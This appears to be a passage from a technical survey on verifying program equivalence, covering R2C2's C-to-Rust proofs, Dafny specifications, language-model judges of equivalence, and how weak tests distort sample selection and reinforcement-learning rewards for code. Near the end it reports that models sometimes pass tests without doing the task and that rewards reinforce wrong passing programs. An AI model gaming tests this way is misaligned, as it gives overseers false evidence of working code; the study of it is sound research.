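### R2C2: from C to Rust

Kim and colleagues' R2C2 compares complete functions written in C and Rust. Developers want to translate old C code to Rust because Rust rules out many of the memory errors that C allows. The existing formal definitions of the two languages describe behaviour in different terms, so R2C2 compiles both programs to LLVM IR and compares them there.

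One example is a function that reports whether a list contains a duplicate. Both versions copy the list, sort the copy and compare neighbouring elements. R2C2 checks them like this:

1. **Match the inputs.** The C function takes the address of an array and a separate length, while the Rust function takes a slice, which combines the two. An AI agent pairs them up and records that both stand for a list of integers.
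2. **Compile.** Clang and the Rust compiler produce LLVM IR, with settings that keep the two versions similar.
3. **Relate the data.** In C, the copy is a plain block of numbers. In Rust, it is a `Vec`, which holds an address, a length and a capacity. R2C2 has a definition of the list that each form represents, so a proof can state that both copies hold the same list despite their different layouts.
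4. **Write the proof.** R2C2 generates the theorem and the parts of the proof that are the same for every translation. A second agent proves the rest by stepping through both programs together. After the copying, both hold the original list, and after the sorting, both hold the same sorted list. On each turn of the loop, both compare the same two neighbours, so they return the same answer.
5. **Check the result.** Rocq checks the proof, and R2C2 makes sure that the agent hasn't added axioms or placeholders. If the agent thinks the theorem is false, it proposes an input, and R2C2 runs both programs on it.

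The researchers had a GPT-6 model translate 519 C programs from an existing benchmark. The programs average 13 lines, and the longest has 154.

| Outcome | Translations |
|---|---|
| Proved correct | 486 |
| Genuine counterexample | 3 |
| False counterexample | 23 |
| Unsupported feature | 7 |

All three genuine errors are obscure. One C program stores the length of a string in a 32-bit `int`. If the string has 2³² + 3 characters (more than four gigabytes), the stored length is 3, so the program copies only three characters. The Rust version processes the whole string and stops with an error. The other two translations differ from the original only when memory allocation fails, in which case the C program receives a null pointer and the Rust program stops. Kim and colleagues accept that some people would call those two translations correct.

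The 23 false counterexamples come from comparing LLVM IR instead of source code. In one, the C program calculates `sum + 1`, which is undefined when `sum` is the largest `int`, so a Rust translation may do anything for that value. But Clang compiled the addition into an instruction that wraps around, so the LLVM IR had a defined result, which the Rust version didn't match. Integer overflow caused 20 of the 23, and reading past the end of a row in a two-dimensional array caused the other 3.

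R2C2 didn't prove those 23 translations correct either, and the 7 with unsupported features are also undecided. An evaluator who accepted only proved translations might therefore reject up to 30 correct ones, or 5.8% of the total.

### Bounded checkers on the same translations

Kim and colleagues also ran two earlier tools. VERT combines random tests with a solver-based search that follows each loop for at most 14 iterations. RustAssure executes both programs symbolically and measures how similar the resulting formulas are.

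| Tool | No difference found | Difference reported | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 147 | 74 | 298 |

VERT reported counterexamples for 120 translations that R2C2 had proved correct, but none was genuine. In 65 cases, VERT used invalid inputs, such as an array together with the wrong length. In 32, it required equal results where refinement allows a difference, for example because the C program has undefined behaviour. The remaining 23 came from faulty preparation of the code, such as replacing 64-bit decimal numbers with 32-bit ones.

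Neither tool gave a valid counterexample for any of the three wrong translations. VERT flagged the string-length program but gave an invalid input, and RustAssure reported a difference in that program without giving an input. Both tools failed on the other two.

R2C2 had an advantage on this benchmark because Kim and colleagues chose which data types and library functions to support by looking at these programs. They also specified by hand which inputs each program should accept. On other C code, R2C2 would encounter unsupported features more often until someone extended it.

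R2C2 took an average of 23.3 minutes and $2.91 per translation, not counting the seven failures. The medians were 13 minutes and $1.09. The most expensive proof, for a program with three nested loops, took 5.6 hours and cost $44.31. Validating two functions for reading and writing files in a 312-line image-compression library took 12.6 and 7 hours. A few dollars per proof may be worthwhile for code that will run for years, but it is a lot for scoring thousands of benchmark samples.

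### Equivalence through specifications

An evaluator can also compare two programs through a specification. In Dafny, a function can have preconditions, which restrict its inputs, and postconditions, which its result must satisfy. The verifier uses an SMT solver to prove that the code meets them. Here is a weak postcondition for the leap-year function:

```dafny
ensures IsLeap(year) ==> year % 4 == 0
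```

The postcondition requires every leap year to be divisible by 4. The reference satisfies it, but so do candidates A and B and a function that always returns false. If the postcondition instead gave the full rule, with "if and only if" in place of "implies", it would allow only one result for each year, so any two programs that met it would be equivalent.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLFORGE*, measured how often programs that pass the verifier also match a reference. Their system, SkillForge, has a model write both the specification and the code, and uses the verifier's error messages to choose what to repair. On 178 tasks, the results were:

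| Model | Verified | Verified and proved equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.3% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.9% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.6% | 86.5% |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 12 of the 150 programs that verified were not proved equivalent to their references. That number is best read as an upper limit on how many verified programs were wrong, because some of the 12 may behave the same as their references. To count as equivalent, a program needed the same input and output types as its reference, and Dafny had to prove automatically that the specifications and outputs matched. A correct absolute-value function would fail this check if its postcondition required only that the result not be negative. Dafny could also fail to find a proof for a pair that is equivalent.

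Even that limit is uncertain, because some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The paper analyses 36 tasks that SkillForge solved and a rival method failed, but the rival's reported score implies only 32 failures in total.

In *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for Lean, failed proofs were particularly weak evidence that two specifications differed. Language models tried to prove that generated specifications matched the correct ones and succeeded less than 4% of the time, while more than 40% of the specifications passed testing. Some of those that passed may have been wrong, but many of the proofs probably failed because the models weren't good enough at proving.

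*VeriEquivBench* (2025) uses Dafny, without a reference specification, to prove that the code satisfies its specification and that the specification allows only what the code does. This would expose the weak leap-year postcondition, which allows many different functions. But if a model wrote candidate A and copied A's mistaken rule into the postcondition, the two would match. *AxDafny* has an extra check that helps catch this kind of error. It converts verified programs to Python and runs them on the original programming-contest tests.

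### What the evaluator still has to trust

An R2C2 proof depends on a mathematical description of LLVM IR, including how memory works, on the software that reads LLVM IR files into Rocq, and on descriptions of library functions. For example, if the description of Rust's sorting function were wrong, Rocq could accept a proof for a translation that fails in practice.

The proof also covers only one link between the C source and the Rust program that people will run. If ⊑ means "refines", the whole chain is:

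Rust machine code ⊑ Rust LLVM IR ⊑ C LLVM IR ⊑ C source

R2C2 proves the middle link. The evaluator has to trust the compilers for the other two links, and the bugs that Alive2 found in LLVM show that this trust is sometimes misplaced.

A person should also check the theorem's statement, including any restrictions on the inputs, before relying on the result, just as they should read the postconditions of a Dafny program.

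A faithful translation keeps any mistakes in the reference program, and undefined behaviour in the reference weakens the guarantee further. If a C program divided by zero on every input, any Rust program would refine it, including one that does nothing.

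## Language models as judges of equivalence

A language model can also judge whether two programs behave alike by reading them. In the simplest setup, one prompt contains both programs and a definition of equivalence, and the model outputs yes or no. For a patch to a large project, the model usually works as an agent that can open files and search the code but can't run the project. In *Dockerless* (2026), for example, one sub-agent investigates each question about a patch, and the system turns the evidence into a score.

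The main advantage of using a language model as the judge is that nobody has to install the project and its libraries. A model can also read code that a solver can't handle, such as a call to an unsupported library. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* adds that models are good at ignoring irrelevant details, whereas traditional analysis tools tend to be overcautious. However, a model's answer isn't guaranteed to be right. Researchers measure accuracy on pairs of programs already known to be equivalent or different. Usually half the pairs are equivalent, so guessing scores 50%.

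### Small edits

*What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) introduces SeqCoBench, a benchmark built by making single edits to short Python functions from MBPP. Some edits preserve behaviour, such as renaming a variable or turning `a > b` into `b < a`, while others change it, such as replacing `+` with `-`. The open models of the time were little better than text-similarity scores at telling the two kinds apart. Among the edits that change behaviour, the models made the most errors when `is` was replaced with `is not`.

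Those results are out of date. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o4-mini 500 program pairs from SeqCoBench, and it judged 97% of them correctly.

CETBench is harder. It applies up to five edits in a row to solutions to programming-contest problems. Each type of edit has a version that preserves behaviour and one that breaks it. For instance, negating an `if` condition and swapping its two branches preserves behaviour, while negating the condition without swapping them breaks it. Oza and colleagues ran the contest's tests to check that each edit had the intended effect. The table shows how often three models gave the right answer after the edits.

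| Starting pair | Edits | Right answer | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one solution | Preserving | Equivalent | 98.0% | 97.0% | 90.5% |
| Two copies of one solution | Breaking | Not equivalent | 30.5% | 81.0% | 93.0% |
| Two different correct solutions | Preserving | Equivalent | 76.9% | 71.8% | 54.8% |
| Two different correct solutions | Breaking | Not equivalent | 39.7% | 77.4% | 92.6% |

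The small Qwen model accepted about 70% of the broken copies. GPT-5.1 detected most breaks but rejected nearly half of the pairs of different correct solutions, about the same share as before any edits. Some of those rejections may be defensible, because CETBench's prompts leave out the problem description and so don't specify which inputs the contest permits. Two correct solutions may well differ on an input the contest rules out.

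Models can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Oza and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that, for many correct "not equivalent" verdicts, the model cited a harmless difference between the two algorithms and missed the edit that had broken one of them.

### Restructured programs

*EquiBench* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) has 2,400 pairs of programs in six categories. Wei, Cao and colleagues used compilers and similar tools to produce many pairs that look very different but do the same thing. Four of the categories appear here with the accuracy of o3-mini, the best of the 17 models tested in early 2025.

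| Code | Equivalent pairs | Non-equivalent pairs | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A tool removes code that has no effect | The tool removes code that has an effect | 68.8% |
| GPU kernels | A compiler arranges one calculation in two ways | Two different calculations | 59.0% |
| Assembly | An optimiser finds a new version and proves it equivalent | The new version fails a test | 84.5% |
| Python | Two accepted contest solutions | An accepted and a wrong solution | 84.2% |

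The other two categories also use Python and involve renamed variables. o3-mini scored 78.0% across all six categories. Sun and colleagues also tested o4-mini on two of the Python categories, and it scored 82% on different solutions and 91% on renamed variables. The figures for C, GPU kernels and assembly are for older models.

On GPU kernels, o3-mini recognised only 27.5% of the equivalent pairs, so an evaluator who relied on it would have rejected most correct optimisations. It got 90.5% of the non-equivalent pairs right, but these were easy to reject because they compare entirely different calculations. Wei and colleagues introduced a subtler error into a rearranged kernel that o3-mini had correctly accepted, by deleting a command that makes threads wait for one another. This created a data race, but o3-mini still called the kernels equivalent. It changed its verdict after a hint about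 the missing command, but an evaluator who could give that hint would already know the kernels weren't equivalent.

### Independently written programs

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, PolyHuman, from contest solutions that people wrote in C++, Java and Python. A pair counts as equivalent if both solutions pass all the contest's tests, and as different if only one does. The researchers report accuracy separately for the two kinds of pair, which exposes judges that give almost the same answer every time. Mistral 7B called nearly every pair equivalent, so it scored about 100% on equivalent pairs and at most 3% on the others. On a balanced benchmark, its overall accuracy would be about 50%, the same as guessing.

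The best of the nine models, o4-mini, was right on 80% to 85% of equivalent pairs and 83% to 93% of non-equivalent ones, depending on the languages. It did about as well across languages as within one, but much worse on harder problems. From the easiest problems to the hardest, the share of non-equivalent pairs it judged equivalent rose from 5.5% to 33.3%, while the share of equivalent pairs it recognised fell from 83.0% to 54.2%.

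The verdicts also varied between runs. Sun and colleagues asked o4-mini about each of 900 pairs three times, and its answers were inconsistent for 18% of them. The majority answer was still wrong for 81 pairs.

The most common mistake was to understand the algorithm but miss a detail of the code. In one case, o4-mini judged two programs that collect the prime factors of a number to be equivalent. Only one of them divides each factor out of the number as it goes, so they can produce different lists.

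### Judging patches without running them

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) had an agent judge whether two patches to a repository were equivalent, meaning that every test in the project's suite gives the same result for both. This definition is weaker than functional equivalence, but it let them check the agent's verdicts by running the tests.

One of their examples is an issue in Django, where two-digit years came out wrong for years before 1000. These patches both try to fix it:

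```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]      # patch 1
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)         # patch 2
```

With Python's built-in `format`, both patches would give "76" for the year 476, and an agent with an ordinary prompt declared them equivalent. But the file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date instead of a number, so patch 1 crashes.

Ugare and Chandra's remedy is to have the agent fill in a form. The agent must state what each patch changes, trace what each test would do under both patches, and either name a test whose results differ or conclude that there is none. With the form, the agent looked up `format` and found the error.

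They tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 170 pairs, many of them chosen because the patches look alike but only one passes the tests. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

| Prompt | Non-equivalent pairs accepted | Equivalent pairs rejected | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15 of 70 (21%) | 22 of 100 (22%) | 10 |
| With the form | 12 of 70 (17%) | 7 of 100 (7%) | 28 |

The form mostly reduced false rejections. False acceptances, which usually worry an evaluator more, fell by only three.

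In a second experiment, the agent compared 200 randomly chosen model-written patches, half of them correct, with the reference patches. Its accuracy was 93% with the form and 87% without it. A simple text-similarity score reached 73%, with its threshold tuned on the same 200 patches. The agent's remaining errors came from incomplete tracing, guesses about libraries whose source code wasn't available, and real differences that it noticed but dismissed as irrelevant to the tests.

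The 93% comes from SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks and solutions models may have seen in training. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, used more recent tasks and a harder question. Their agent sees the patch and the tests but not the reference patch, and has to predict whether the patch will pass. They tried an ordinary prompt, Ugare and Chandra's form, and their own system, AgInt. These error rates for Claude Opus 4.8 follow from the accuracy and F1 scores in their paper:

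| Tasks | Method | Failing patches accepted | Passing patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-Live | Ordinary prompt | 55% | 6% |
| SWE-bench-Live | Form | 56% | 6% |
| SWE-bench-Live | AgInt | about 45% | about 13% |
| DeepSWE | Ordinary prompt | 60% | 9% |
| DeepSWE | Form | 57% | 5% |
| DeepSWE | AgInt | about 53% | about 5% |

Overall accuracy was between 66% and 71%. A newer model than the one Ugare and Chandra used still accepted roughly half of the failing patches, and weaker models accepted more. With an ordinary prompt, GLM-5 rejected only 10 of the 64 failing patches from SWE-bench-Live.

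Several differences could explain the gap between 93% and about 70%. On DeepSWE, the judge had no reference patch to compare with, it was less likely to have seen the solutions in training, and each pair consisted of a passing and a failing attempt by the same model at the same task. The experiments don't separate these causes, so the 93% is a poor guide to how well a judge would do on a new project, especially one without a reference.

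Both studies also treat test results as the correct answers, so a judge that predicted them perfectly would still accept every wrong patch that passes the tests. Earlier studies judged 11% to 20% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified to be wrong.

### Checking the model's argument

Ugare and Chandra's form makes an argument easier for a person to check, but no software verifies what the agent writes. AgInt adds some automatic checks. The agent submits its findings one at a time, and ordinary software checks each one before recording it. The software rejects an "accept" verdict if the agent has already recorded that a test would fail, or if part of the required analysis is missing. It also checks that each cited line of code exists, but can't check whether the line supports the agent's claim.

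*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* goes further by checking the logic of an agent's explanation. A second agent turns the explanation into a list of formal facts, such as which variables correspond in the two programs. A logic program then checks whether those facts are enough to establish equivalence. The first agent answered 8 of 20 equivalence questions wrong, and the check caught 6 of those errors.

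A full check would have two parts:

1. The agent's claims are true of the code.
2. The conclusion follows from the claims.

The system checks only the second. Suppose an agent claims that candidate A, the leap-year function without the rule for 400, returns True for 2000 and otherwise matches the reference. Equivalence follows from that claim, so the system would accept the argument, even though candidate A returns False for 2000. Agents do make false claims like this. In one of the paper's examples, the agent assumed that `has_value()` and `IsEmpty()` must be opposites because C++ programmers usually write them that way, and it still reasoned incorrectly after seeing their definitions. In R2C2's proofs about C and Rust, the proof checker works from a formal description of the compiled code, so an agent can't simply assert what a program does.

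### Shared mistakes

A language model's verdict is neither sound nor complete, and asking more models helps less if they make the same mistakes. Sun and colleagues gave o4-mini's 81 persistent errors to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both models also disagreed with the label on 24 of them, and at least one agreed with it on most of the rest. The models may share fewer than 24 mistakes, because some of the 81 labels were faulty.

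The risk is greater when the judge resembles the model that wrote the code. In the Django example, whoever wrote patch 1 presumably assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function, and the judge made the same assumption. A test that runs the line would expose the error. PolyHuman and CETBench start from human-written code, so they don't measure how often a model misses the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

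### Cost, and better uses for a model's judgement

For a short function, running hundreds of tests usually takes less than a second and costs less than a call to a large model, so there is little reason to use the model instead. For a repository, as He and colleagues point out, testing can require downloading the project, building it in an isolated environment and running the suite. But once the environment exists, testing another patch takes only another run, whereas an agent has to read the code again. Ugare and Chandra's agent took an average of 38 steps for each comparison with a reference patch. Shen and colleagues paid about 9 cents for each Claude Opus 5.5 review, which gives a rough idea of the price of a model's verdict. A model judge therefore saves the most when an evaluator has a few candidates from each of many projects, and the least on a benchmark that tests thousands of candidates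 on the same tasks.

A model's opinion is more useful when the evaluator can confirm it by running code. He et al. tested this approach on suspected crashes in Java code. An agent using GLM-5 wrote a small program to trigger each crash, and AgInt ran the program and accepted only a crash at the suspected line. On 142 pairs of faulty and corrected methods, AgInt confirmed every fault and raised no false alarms, although the agent submitted attempts for 138 of the corrected methods. On real projects, it reproduced 293 of 475 suspected crashes. The average cost across the crash and resource-leak experiments was $3.66 per suspected bug, so the method suits cases that deserve a closer look.

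An evaluator with a reference program can do the same for equivalence by having a model generate an input, then running both programs to see whether they differ on that input. PatchDiff and CodeHacker already use models this way.

Disagreements between a model and the tests can also reveal faulty tests. Sun and colleagues examined 72 of o4-mini's apparent errors and found the model's answer defensible in 17. Thirteen of these involved problems with several valid outputs, so two correct programs could give different answers. In the other four, the model had correctly identified a difference between programs that the contest's tests had treated as equivalent.

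## Test verdicts used to select and train models

If weak tests accept a few wrong programs in a benchmark, the model's score is a few points too high. The same mistakes do more harm when somebody generates many programs and keeps one that passes, or trains a model to write more programs like the ones that pass.

Suppose that each program a model writes for some task is correct with probability 0.10, wrong but passing with probability 0.05, and failing otherwise. As a measurement, the tests give 15% instead of 10%. Now suppose a user generates several programs and keeps one that passes, if there is one:

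| Programs generated | At least one passes | User gets a correct one | User gets a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

With 20 programs, the pass@k score would be 96%, but the user would get a correct program only 64% of the time. A passing program is correct with probability 0.10/0.15, or two in three, however many programs the user generates. The tests reject 94% of wrong programs, but the probability is still this low because wrong programs are nine times as common as correct ones.

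Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general formula. If a program is both correct and accepted with probability a, and accepted with probability s, the chance of ending up with a correct program after N samples is

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the chance of success approaches a/s but never exceeds it. In the example, going from 20 to 40 programs raises the chance from 0.64 to 0.67. Keeping 20 programs but halving the share of wrong programs that pass would raise it to 0.74.

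The ceiling applies to a user who chooses arbitrarily among the programs that pass the tests. Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning, which picks from the largest group of programs that behave alike, can exceed it if the correct programs match in behavior while the wrong ones differ from one another.

### Harder tasks and the cost of mistakes

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested whether a weak model can match a strong one by generating programs until one passes the unit tests. The study used HumanEval's original tests to select programs and the larger HumanEval+ suite to judge them, and did the same with MBPP. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For several models, that share was so large that even unlimited attempts couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

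The share of wrong programs among those accepted also rises with the number of attempts, because the model solves the easy tasks early and rarely writes a correct program for those that remain. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same effect for mathematics problems. Suppose a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers. If one answer in ten passes, about 9% of the accepted answers are wrong, but if only one in fifty passes, about half are. Human experts who rechecked accepted answers also found more errors on problems that had needed more samples.

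Stroebl and colleagues then gave a correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for a wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computation was free. If the penalty is high enough, it is best not to use the model at all.

The best number of attempts can be small when tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 50% of programs correct and 1% wrong but passing, and half are hard, with 1% correct and 5% wrong but passing. If the penalty for a wrong program that passes equals the reward for a correct one, the average result is best after four attempts. By then the model has solved nearly all the easy tasks, and the programs that pass on further attempts are mostly wrong ones for the hard tasks. The best number was much higher for some models, such as Code Llama, particularly when the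 penalty was small.

Stroebl and colleagues consider false rejections less serious, because the user can generate more programs. That is true if the tests accept no wrong programs. But in the example at the start of this section, tests that also rejected half of the correct programs would lower the ceiling from two thirds to one half.

### Choosing how many programs to generate

Iyengar repeated the comparison with 17 models on HumanEval+ and found an apparently opposite pattern. The original tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model's wrong programs are more likely to pass, but it writes fewer of them. At Iyengar's rates, about 12% of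 the passing programs would be wrong for a weak model that is right 10% of the time, compared with about 3% for a strong model that is right 90% of the time.

Adding tests raises the maximum share of accepted programs that can be correct, but sometimes slowly. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025), a single test accepted 86.3% of the wrong programs that a small model wrote for programming-contest problems, and ten tests still accepted 60.1%. If the tests' mistakes had been independent, ten tests would have accepted only 23%. If 10% of that model's programs were correct, at most about 16% of the programs that passed ten tests would be correct.

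Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a small set of programs with known verdicts to estimate how often the model is right and how often the checker errs. It then chooses which models to use, how many programs to generate, and how strictly to check them. Its best version came within 0.65 percentage points of the best possible choice in every setting, while each fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting.

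Always filtering patches can lower the success rate. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent that made one attempt per issue solved 32.5% of issues. When a language model screened the patches and rejected those it scored below 0.5, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the screening discarded correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. SPLIT used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

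### Errors in a training reward

In reinforcement learning for code, a model writes a group of programs for each task, and each program gets a reward based on its test results. Training then makes programs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a group of eight contains one correct program, one wrong program that passes the tests, and six that fail. The two passing programs get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the average is 0.25 and training reinforces the wrong program that passed as much as the correct one.

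The damage depends on whether the errors are random. If the tests accept a share ρ⁺ of wrong programs and reject a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, regardless of which programs they are, the useful signal shrinks by a factor of

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such errors. For the tests in the opening example, J is 0.94, so little is lost. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that random errors mainly slow learning down as long as J stays positive.

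In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested how incorrect verdicts affect training by corrupting rewards while training Qwen3 8B on MBPP. With a set probability, they reversed every test result for a group of programs. With up to 20% corruption, the final score stayed within about one point of normal training, though the uncertainty at 20% allows a loss of nearly three points. At 40%, the score dropped substantially. With 20% corruption, four groups in five push the model in the right direction and one pushes it in the opposite direction, so 60% of the signal remains.

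Weak tests accept the same wrong program every time, so their errors don't average out as random errors do. Plesner and colleagues didn't model these repeated errors directly, but they also tried replacing the tests with language models that predicted the results. The best score during training was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for real tests. Each judge was used in only one training run.

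Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied gaps that occur naturally in MBPP's tests. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or those plus roughly a hundred more per task from MBPP+. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points. But on new tasks, the model trained with the larger suite was only 0.2 points better, and the true difference was probably below 0.75 points.

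About half of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were definitely wrong. The untrained model already produced the same wrong results, and their share did not grow during training. This suggests that training reinforced existing mistakes and did not teach the model to look for weak tests. The experiment covered only small models and 400 training steps, so it gives little reassurance about larger models trained for longer.

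Models sometimes pass tests without doing the task, which is possible because tests accept some wrong solutions. Zhang cites a 2026 audit by Rajan in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks from two public collections accepted at least one wrong solution. Yao and colleagues judged 34.4% of the passing candidates in their audit to be wrong. These figures include genuine attempts that contain mistakes, so they don't measure how often models pass a task's tests without attempting it.

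Zhang could also predict before training which tasks would later reward wrong programs (a correlation of 0.80) by running both sets of tests on just 16 programs per task from the untrained model.

### Training with better tests

He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, built HardTests, a set of 26,600 contest problems with generated tests. Some of the test inputs target likely mistakes or slow algorithms. The tests from TACO, an older dataset, were much weaker on difficult problems. Among programs by a 7-billion-parameter model that passed, only 18% were correct with TACO's tests, compared with 56% with HardTests. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on the same 5,000 or so problems with each set of tests and evaluated it on 105 others:

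| Qwen3-4B | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

The two trained models differ by fewer than three problems on pass@1, which could easily be chance, and by eight on pass@10.

He and colleagues also tried the simpler method of training the model on its own earlier answers. Training on answers that passed HardTests gave a pass@1 of 36.0%, and training on answers that failed gave 34.0%. Both are below the model's score before this training, so selecting answers with good tests reduced the loss in pass@1 but didn't prevent it.

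Wang and colleagues, who built the CodeContests+ dataset of contest problems with corrected tests, trained a 32-billion-parameter model once with the old tests and once with the new ones. It scored 81.2% on medium problems with the new tests and 78.6% with the old ones, and the gains on easy and hard problems were about one point or less. The old tests rejected nearly every correct solution to thousands of problems. A model learns almost nothing from such a problem, because its correct and incorrect programs get the same reward. Fewer false rejections may therefore explain much of the improvement.

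A later comparison casts some doubt on both results. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, trained Qwen3-32B with five sets of tests for the same problems. On LiveCodeBench, the model scored 65.3% after training with HardTests, which they reimplemented, and 65.4% with CodeContests+, slightly below the 65.8% with tests that a language model had written directly. It scored 68.4% with their own set, RobustTests. To create RobustTests, a model writes programs that pass some but not all of the existing tests, then looks for inputs that make them fail. About half a percentage point of the gain came from a small reward for programs that pass only some tests.

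The conflict may come from the choice of problems. RobustTests kept only those that Qwen3-32B solved in 20% to 90% of its attempts, which removes problems whose tests reject everything. Each of the three teams also found that its own tests worked best, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### ReViSQL

Training models to write database queries has the same problem when the reward depends only on matching the gold query's result. Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, measured how often this reward goes to a wrong query. They trained Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, and checked the rewarded queries with VeriEQL, the bounded equivalence checker. Over 300 training steps, VeriEQL found that an average of 32.8% of the rewarded queries weren't equivalent to the gold query, and this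 share didn't fall as the model improved.

In one case, the gold query averaged a customer's order totals, while the model's query averaged the prices of individual items. The results matched because each of that customer's orders contained a single item.

The 32.8% is an estimate. VeriEQL sometimes reports differences that don't occur in a real database, and the researchers simplified every column to either integers or text, which could add more false ones. But they allowed only two rows per table and 30 seconds per check, so VeriEQL must have missed some real differences.

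Their system, ReViSQL-BIRD, includes the check in the reward:

| Result on the stored database | VeriEQL's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the gold query's | Not run | 0 |
| Matches | No difference within the bound | 1 |
| Matches | Time-out or unsupported query | 1 |
| Matches | Not equivalent | 0.8 |

Zhu and colleagues kept most of the reward for refuted queries because they don't fully trust VeriEQL. The effect of the deduction depends on the rest of the group. If half of the queries earn 1 and half earn 0.8, the average is 0.9, and training makes the refuted ones less likely. If half earn 0.8 and the others fail, the average is 0.4, and training makes the refuted ones more likely. The usual method also divides by the spread of the rewards, so the deduction has no effect in the second case.

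ReViSQL-BIRD also has two rules about using the hints that come with a question, and it deducts 0.1 for each rule the model breaks. The researchers compared several versions on 498 BIRD questions with corrected gold queries. The table shows the change in percentage points from the untrained model.

| Training data | Reward | Original questions | Corrected questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD's original training set | Full ReViSQL-BIRD reward | −7.0 | −5.0 |
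| 2,500 corrected examples | Result matching only | +7.2 | +5.0 |
| 2,500 corrected examples | Full ReViSQL-BIRD reward | +10.0 | +8.8 |

The best version answered 93.8% of the corrected questions correctly, about the same as the 93.0% that BIRD reports for people on a different set of questions. The full reward added 2.8 and 3.8 points on top of the gain from corrected data, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the equivalence check from that of the rules about hints.

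Correcting the training data mattered more than adding the equivalence check to the reward. SQL experts had found errors in 61% of the examples they examined, and training on the uncorrected set made the model worse even with the check, because a stricter comparison with a wrong gold query still rewards the wrong behaviour. For example, many of the original gold queries failed to remove duplicates, and a model trained on uncorrected data used `DISTINCT` correctly in only 5 of the 30 test problems that needed it.
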